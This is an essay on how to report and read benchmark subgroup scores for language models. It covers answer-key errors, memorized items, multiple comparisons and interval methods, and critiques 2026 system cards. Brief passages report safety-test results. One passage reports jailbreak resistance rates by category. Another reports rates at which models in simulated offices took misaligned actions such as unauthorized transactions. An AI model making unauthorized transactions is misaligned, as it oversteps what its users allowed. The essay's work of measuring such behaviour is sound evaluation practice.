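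Other slices are biased by mistake. Suppose the answer key is wrong for five of the 20 contract-law questions, so the model can get credit only on the other 15. Its score will average 60%, even though it answers 80% of the questions correctly. Other models will score badly too, which will seem to confirm the weakness. With 1,000 questions and the same share of errors in the key, the interval would narrow around 60%, and the evaluators would become more confident of a weakness that doesn't exist. A correction for multiple comparisons wouldn't help, because the low score is not due to chance.

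Real answer keys can be this bad. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues examined a sample of MMLU questions and found errors in 57% of those on virology. This may partly explain why models were so hard to tell apart in that subject.

Training data can have the opposite effect and raise a score. If the model has memorized the answers to ten of the 20 astronomy questions, its score will average 90%, and its chance of a perfect score rises from 1.2% to 11%. If it then scored 100%, the evaluators would be right that the score had a cause, but wrong to call that cause a strength in astronomy.

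Benchmark makers also choose questions because earlier models failed on them. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, screened out questions that leading models could already answer. Suppose models A and B both have a true accuracy of 80% on law questions, and their errors are unrelated. On a slice of only the questions that A always gets wrong, A scores 0% and B averages 80%. Real models share many of their errors, so the gap would be smaller, but the slice would still be unfair to A. If the makers screened only the law questions this way, A would also look much worse at law than at everything else.

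The usual checks catch some of these problems and miss others.

| Reason for the odd score | Same items, run again | New items from the same writers |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the model's answers | Averaging several runs removes most of it | Usually goes away |
| Luck in the choice of items | Remains | Usually goes away |
| Errors in the answer key | Remains | Remains if the writers make the same errors |
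| Items in the training data | Remains | Goes away if the items are newer than the model |
| Items chosen because a model failed them | Remains | Remains if the writers choose them the same way |

An evaluator who confirms a low score on new items has addressed chance as an explanation, but someone who knows the subject still needs to read the questions and check the answer key.

### Who chooses the pattern

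Granville and Martin open with a table of the prime race at 22 round values of *x*, and 4*k* + 3 is ahead in every row. On the next page they admit that they cheated by leaving out the values where 4*k* + 1 leads. They gained only a good story by doing this, and any reader with a computer could have caught them.

People who publish slice scores often have more at stake than number theorists do. A developer may want customers to see a model's strengths, while a competitor may want them to see its weaknesses. In one test of the invented model, the five highest of the 50 scores average about 94% and the five lowest about 64%. The developer could publish only the highest five and the competitor only the lowest five, and every number would be correct. Readers often lack the questions and the model's answers, so they may not be able to check the other scores.

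Selection doesn't require an ulterior motive. Guy picked his examples because they were entertaining, and an evaluator may put the contract law score in a summary just because it stands out. But when the choice affects sales or reputations, readers have more reason to ask what the other 45 scores were.

### When a few cases are enough

Zeilberger dedicated his paper against overstating Guy's warnings to Guy himself, on Guy's hundredth birthday. Most of it came from another paper. A co-author had asked him to take it out, and Zeilberger conceded that mathematics and opinions about mathematics should not be mixed. Ekhad, Sloane and Zeilberger, in *Automated Proofs (or Disproofs) of Linear Recurrences Satisfied by Pisot Sequences*, finished three days earlier and also dedicated to Guy, supply mathematics that supports his point. (Shalosh B. Ekhad is Zeilberger's computer.)

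A Pisot sequence starts with two whole numbers. To get each new term, one squares the last term, divides by the one before it, and rounds to the nearest whole number. Starting from 4 and 7, this gives 12, 21, 37, 65 and so on. The terms seem to follow a simpler rule:

*a*ₙ = 2*a*ₙ₋₁ − *a*ₙ₋₂ + *a*ₙ₋₃

Someone had checked the rule up to *n* = 50,000, and the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences listed it as a conjecture. The sequence that starts with 30 and 989 seems to follow a similar rule, which holds up to *n* = 15,888 and then fails.

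A short calculation distinguishes the two cases, even though their terms look alike. The simpler rule gives the right term as long as its result differs from the unrounded value by less than ½. For the sequence from 4 and 7, this difference shrinks by about a quarter at each step. Once it is safely below ½ it stays there, so checking only the first few terms by computer completes a proof. For the other sequence, the difference is about 0.275 × 1.0000376^*n*, which grows so slowly that it reaches ½ only after almost 16,000 terms. Ekhad and colleagues turned this reasoning into a program that proved conjectured rules for 21 sequences in the encyclopedia.

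With the right theory, a handful of cases can therefore be stronger evidence than 15,888 cases without it. The same is true of benchmarks to a lesser degree. Suppose a model gets all five items in a slice wrong. If its true accuracy were 80%, this would happen by luck about once in 3,000 tests. Suppose also that the evaluators know from experience that about one slice in 100 has a misaligned answer key, which marks every answer wrong. The chance that this slice has one is then about 97%. Five items are ample evidence because the evaluators already knew of a fault that would produce exactly this result, and they can confirm it by opening the file.

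They had no such knowledge about contract law. "Contracts depend on fine points of wording" would fit a score of 45% or 70% as well as it fits 60%, and they would have thought of a similar sentence for almost any subject at the bottom of the list. To use Zeilberger's point, they would need an explanation that predicts something they have not yet seen. If the model loses track of references between clauses, it should do worse on new contracts with many such references than on equally long ones with none.

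## What evaluation reports do and how they could guard against chance findings

The evaluators in the invented example published two of their 50 scores. They did not say how many items were in each slice, how precise the scores were or how many other subjects they had looked at. Real evaluation reports often leave out some of this information too.

### Subscores without error bars

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences. A team of 29 experts answered the same questions about each paper. They recorded slice scores, which are scores for subsets of the items such as levels of difficulty, in 363 cases and none in 91. (The counts add up to slightly more than 445.) About four in five benchmarks therefore came with slice scores, but only 16% of the papers used an uncertainty estimate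 or statistical test to compare results. Even if all of those papers reported slice scores, at least 280 others must have published them without an uncertainty estimate or test.

The counts are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This imprecision matters little because the gap between four in five and one in six is so wide.

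The review ends with a checklist for benchmark makers. The items include measuring each part of an ability separately, justifying the sample size, and giving uncertainty estimates for all "primary scores", but none covers multiple comparisons. Someone could follow the checklist, divide a benchmark into 50 parts, put an interval on the total, and still present the lowest-scoring part as a weakness.

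Bean and colleagues accept that confidence intervals may sometimes be too expensive, which is reasonable if the interval requires many runs of an expensive test. But when items are scored right or wrong, anyone can calculate a Wilson interval from the score and the number of items, without running the test again.

### Two system cards from September 2026

The review covered academic papers up to 2024, but most people learn about new models from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, came out on September 1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. The next table describes four sets of results from these system cards. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

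| Results | Slices | Items per slice | Intervals | Slices singled out in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single harmful requests | 16 policy areas in 7 languages, combined into one total | Not stated | For the total | Illegal substances, disordered eating, targeted violence |
| Anthropic, Global MMLU | 42 languages, combined into one average | Not stated | None mentioned | None |
| OpenAI, jailbreaks | 5 categories of request | Not stated | For every slice | None |
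| OpenAI, misaligned actions at work | 7 kinds of outcome | Not stated | None | None |

Neither developer mentions a correction for multiple comparisons alongside these results.

On single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to illegal substances but gives no score for that area. If the 16 areas are equally large, the score there must have fallen by more than 13 points. The margins of error in separate tables for three other areas suggest about 1,700 or more answers from Fable 5.1 in each. With that many answers, chance could hardly produce a 13-point drop. Anthropic also reports that the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. This weakness is well supported, though readers would understand it better if they could see all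 16 scores.

A large subgroup can also show a real difference that is played down in the text. On requests about disordered eating, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 95.69% of the time (±0.96 points), compared with 97.88% (±0.66 points) for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The rate of harmful responses doubled, from 2.1% to 4.3%. The gap is almost twice the combined margin and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 16 areas, but Anthropic describes the two models as comparable in this area. The margins may be somewhat too narrow if the same requests appear in several languages, but they offer little support for calling the results equal.

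The same is true of the smaller test of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% of them and Mythos 5 in 54%, each with a margin of error of 14 points. These results are consistent with about 50 conversations per model, so the 6-point difference is weak evidence that the models differ. Anthropic reports the margins and warns readers not to compare scores between areas, because each area has its own marking rules.

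Perfect scores appear without a margin of error. The earlier Fable 5, running with its normal instructions in the Claude app, scored 100% on these conversations. If that score also came from about 50 conversations, the model's true rate could be as low as 93%. This is the zero-width interval problem described earlier, which a Wilson or exact interval would fix.

Reporting only an average avoids false findings about slices, but it can hide real ones. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU. It would get the same average if it scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the other.

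OpenAI gives a 95% interval for every category in its table of jailbreak results. The widths imply between 350 and 400 prompts per category, which is enough to find real differences between slices. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models that OpenAI added to the card later in September, swap ranks between two categories. Sol resisted 85.8% of the attacks in one category of biological risk and Luna 73.8%, but on cyberattacks Sol resisted 79.8% and Luna 87.5%. If the results are independent, the cyberattack gap has a p-value of about 0.003, which passes a Bonferroni correction for the five categories but not for all 50 comparisons between the table's five models. The evidence of a difference is therefore good for a reader who planned to compare these two models from the start, but weaker for one who found the reversal by searching the table.

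The table of misaligned actions is harder to interpret. It shows how often models working in simulated offices did things such as making unauthorized transactions. OpenAI reports that instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation reduced Astra's overall rate from 3.4% to 3.0%. If the runs were independent, that drop would be significant only with at least about 15,000 runs under each condition, and the card doesn't include the number of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, which would be significant even with a few hundred runs.

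Several of Astra's entries in that table are 0.0%, which shows little unless readers know how many runs each entry covers. OpenAI does warn, when discussing a different test, that observing no attacks does not show the model would respect every boundary.

### "Not statistically significant"

OpenAI also comments on individual categories where a new model did worse than an old one. It describes Astra's lower score on hateful images, and Sol's on extremism, as not statistically significant. This is better than leaving readers to guess whether the drops are significant, but in a category with few test items, even a large change may not be statistically significant.

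In OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, the scores for extremism are 90.6%, 92.5% and 94.3%, which match 48, 49 and 50 right answers out of 53. In McNemar's test, one model must lead by at least six items before the difference can be significant. Failures could therefore more than double, from three to eight of the 53 requests, without the change being statistically significant. A confidence interval for the change would show readers that such a large increase is hard to rule out.

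Several small improvements can be better evidence than one large one. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories of a safety test for users under 18. If the two models were equally good and the categories independent, Astra would do better in all six by chance only once in 64 tests. The result supports the claim that Astra is safer overall for these users, but not OpenAI's remark about which categories improved most.

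Reading a model's answers can explain an odd subgroup score when statistics can't. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 86.8% on hateful content. The company investigated and explained in a footnote that the score was due to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. In the same table, GPT-5.5 scored 92.5% on extremism, where the three other models had scored 100%, but that result had no such footnote. If developers read the answers only when a score looks odd, they will miss faulty items in subgroups whose scores look ordinary.

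### Rules for subgroups in medicine

Medical journals have had explicit rules for subgroups for almost 20 years. Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007) set out these rules for *The New England Journal of Medicine* in *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials*, after checking a year of the journal's articles. Of 97 trials, 59 reported results for subgroups. For 40 of those, readers could not tell whether the researchers had planned any of the subgroup analyses before seeing the data. Fifteen trials claimed that a treatment worked differently in some group, and only two of these warned about the number of comparisons.

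The guidelines follow the order of an article:

- The abstract may mention a subgroup only if the researchers planned the analysis, it concerns a main outcome of the trial, and they interpret it in light of all the planned subgroup analyses.
- The methods section gives the number of planned analyses and how many of them the article reports, and does the same for unplanned ones. It also explains how the researchers dealt with false positives.
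- The results section shows the effect in every subgroup with a confidence interval, along with a test of whether the effect differs between subgroups.
- The discussion avoids reading too much into differences and brings in evidence from other studies.

Statisticians call the test in the third rule an interaction test. Without it, evaluators of AI models can easily conclude that an update helped with one subject but not another because only one of the gains is significant. Suppose a new version of a model gains 12 points on law questions (p = 0.04) and 8 points on medical questions (p = 0.17), each with a standard error of 5.8 points. Only the gain in law is significant, but the two gains differ by just 4 points, and that difference has a standard error of 8.2 points. The results therefore give no reason to think that the update helped one subject more than the other.

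Wang and colleagues also warn against planning many analyses in the belief that planning alone prevents chance findings. If the invented evaluators had listed all 50 subjects before the test, they would have been just as likely to find a low score by chance.

Instead of using a formal correction, researchers may report how many significant results chance would produce. The guidelines cite a trial of calcium and vitamin D in 36,282 women, which compared four kinds of fracture across 15 characteristics of the women, for a total of 60 analyses. The article gave "up to three" as the number of significant results to expect by chance. Three is the average, however, and if the analyses were independent, chance would produce four or more about 35% of the time. Even so, a reader who knows that there were 60 analyses will give a single significant result less weight.

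The rules do not seem to have changed practice much. *No improvement in the reporting of clinical trial subgroup effects* (2016) compared trials in leading medical journals at three points in time. Among those with subgroup analyses, the share that used appropriate methods fell from 77% in 2007 to 63% in 2013. The evidence for a decline is weak, because the interval for the yearly trend extends to no change, but there was clearly no great improvement.

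Two other results from the same study may apply to AI developers. The odds of using appropriate methods were about a third as high for industry-funded trials as for other trials. The odds of reporting subgroups at all were about half as high for trials with a significant main result as for those without one, as one would expect if some researchers turn to subgroups when the main result disappoints them. A developer whose model has an unimpressive total score has a similar reason to look for subjects in which it did well.

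### Official guidance on AI evaluation

The US guidance in NIST AI 800-3 focuses on uncertainty. Keller and colleagues warn that some common ways of calculating benchmark results give invalid uncertainty estimates or rest on assumptions that evaluators have not recognized. They ask evaluators to distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from its accuracy on all similar items.

If the invented model always gives the same answers, its 60% score is exact for those 20 contract-law questions but only a rough estimate of its accuracy on contract-law questions in general.

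Reports do not always state whether a published margin describes variation between runs or luck in the choice of tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 completed 19.09% of 1,235 legal tasks, with a margin of "± 0.92, n=5". The "n=5" suggests that the margin describes variation between five runs of the same tasks. Luck in the choice of tasks could shift the score by up to about 2.2 points in either direction.

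Developers don't have to use the methods in the guidance. But the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to document how accurate a system is for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used. The Act doesn't set a minimum group size or require confidence intervals, so a provider could report a score from 12 people as if it were as reliable as one from 12,000.

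### Before the test

The first safeguard is a dated list of the slices, written before anyone sees the model's answers. For most slices, the evaluators only need to record that they will report a score. Where they expect a difference, they should record its direction, its rough size and the test they will use. They should also decide in advance which items to exclude. Anthropic excluded 16 of the original 1,251 legal tasks because of faulty data and stated that it had identified them before testing.

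The list also needs a minimum slice size, which depends on how small a difference the evaluators want to detect. The next table shows how far below 80% a model's true accuracy on a weak slice must be for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the weakness. It assumes that the model's true accuracy is 80% on most slices and uses the bell-curve approximation.

| Items in the slice | If the evaluators test only this slice | If they test 50 slices (Bonferroni) |
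|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 points | 37 points |
| 50 | 15 points | 23 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 16 points |
| 250 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 5 points |

With only 1,000 items, the evaluators could merge the 50 subjects into ten groups of 100 items each. They could then detect a group that scored 14 points below the rest. But a weakness in contract law alone would be harder to see, because its score would be averaged with those of four other subjects. They can still report the 50 subject scores, as long as they decide beforehand not to draw conclusions from them.

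### In the table and the text

The table should include every slice on the list, in an order that doesn't depend on the scores, with the number of right answers and the number of items. Reporting 12 of 20 as "60.0%" suggests more precision than the score has. Each slice also needs an interval that works for small samples. If the evaluators shrink the scores, they should print the raw scores as well.

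Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for the number of subgroups. The invented model had a typical score on the third subject in this table extract.

| Subject | Right answers | 95% interval | Interval adjusted for 50 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 20 of 20 | 84–100% | 65–100% |
| Contract law | 12 of 20 | 39–78% | 27–86% |
| Geology | 16 of 20 | 58–92% | 44–95% |

The ordinary intervals for astronomy and contract law both exclude 80%, so a careful reader might take them as proof of a difference. The intervals adjusted with the Bonferroni correction both include 80%.

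An evaluation report should state how many comparisons the evaluators made, including any with other prompts, marking rules or versions of the model. It should separate planned comparisons from patterns that someone noticed afterwards. It should list the unplanned patterns as things to test, and call them findings only if they hold up on new items.

The original report on the invented model said, in effect, that it was particularly strong in astronomy (100%) and weak in contract law (60%). An accurate version would be longer:

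> The model answered 80% of the 1,000 questions correctly. Its scores in the 50 subjects (20 questions each) ranged from 60% in contract law to 100% in astronomy. A model that was equally good at every subject would score 60% or lower in at least one of them about 80% of the time, and 100% in at least one about 44% of the time. The evaluators predicted neither result, and neither is significant after correction for 50 subjects. These scores do not establish a strength in astronomy or a weakness in contract law. The evaluators will test contract law again with 60 new questions.

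In the summary at the front of the report, the first sentence is enough.

### After publication

Readers can check slice scores properly only if they have the result for each item. When Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU, only the models' totals were public, so he constructed artificial lists of right and wrong answers that matched them. He could not use a paired test, which would have been more sensitive. Some of the gaps he found not significant might have been significant with the real answers.

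His software requires only a table with one row per answer, giving the item, the model and the score, with optional columns for the slice and the attempt number. If evaluators released such a table, outsiders could calculate intervals, compare models item by item, look for slices that overlap and see whether a weakness comes from a few related questions.

Evaluators often have good reasons to keep the questions secret. Published questions can end up in training data, and some questions describe how to do dangerous things. But the table can identify each question by a code, so evaluators can release the scores without the text. Readers could then check the statistics, though not whether the answer key is right or the slice labels make sense. An outside evaluator with access to the questions could check the key and the labels.

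Corrections should stay visible too. OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes at the top of its card. In an entry from September 22, the company reported that it had revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly. Anyone who had relied on the old scores could find out that they had changed.

### Objections

Few people read long tables. Anthropic's card runs to more than 200 pages, and a full table of 16 policy areas in seven languages would add 112 rows for each model. Wang and colleagues recommend a forest plot, which draws every subgroup's interval as a horizontal line on a common scale. In a forest plot of the invented benchmark, the adjusted intervals would nearly always cross the vertical line at 80%, and readers would quickly see that no subject stood out. The full table can go into a data file for the few people who need it.

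Reporting item counts, intervals and the number of comparisons costs almost nothing, because evaluators already have the data. New items are more expensive. If a single task costs hundreds of dollars, evaluators may not be able to afford enough of them to confirm the result for even one slice. They can then describe what the model did on the tasks they have, without generalizing to the whole category.

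Developers should not have to confirm a dangerous weakness before warning about it. Suppose the 60% score came from requests for help with building weapons rather than from contract law. The developer should restrict the model first and then write new test requests, because an unnecessary two-week restriction does less harm than a dangerous model. It can immediately tell the public that the model complied with 8 of 20 requests and that a larger test will follow. This statement is accurate even if the model turns out to be no worse in this category than in others.

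In one real case, expert reviewers noticed that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 sometimes described self-harm as an effective way to cope with difficult emotions. Before launch, Anthropic added instructions against this to its app, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Because the responses were undesirable in themselves, the company didn't first have to prove that the model did worse on self-harm than on other subjects.

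The hardest objection is that people will quote an exploratory result as a fact, whatever its label. Medical trials suggest this concern is justified. Of the 15 trials that claimed a difference between subgroups, four put it in the abstract, the part most people read, even though the articles had passed through editors and reviewers. Developers publish their own system cards, and nobody can make them remove a sentence.

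Someone who copies "contract law: 60%" from a table can easily lose the label, which is usually in a note at the top of the page. If the table gives the score as "12 of 20", the sample size is at least copied with it. Evaluators can also leave unconfirmed slices out of summaries, charts and announcements, so that anyone who wants to quote one has to take it from the full table. Some people will still do that, especially competitors, but then they would be making the claim themselves, and readers could use the full table to show that the score was the lowest of 50.
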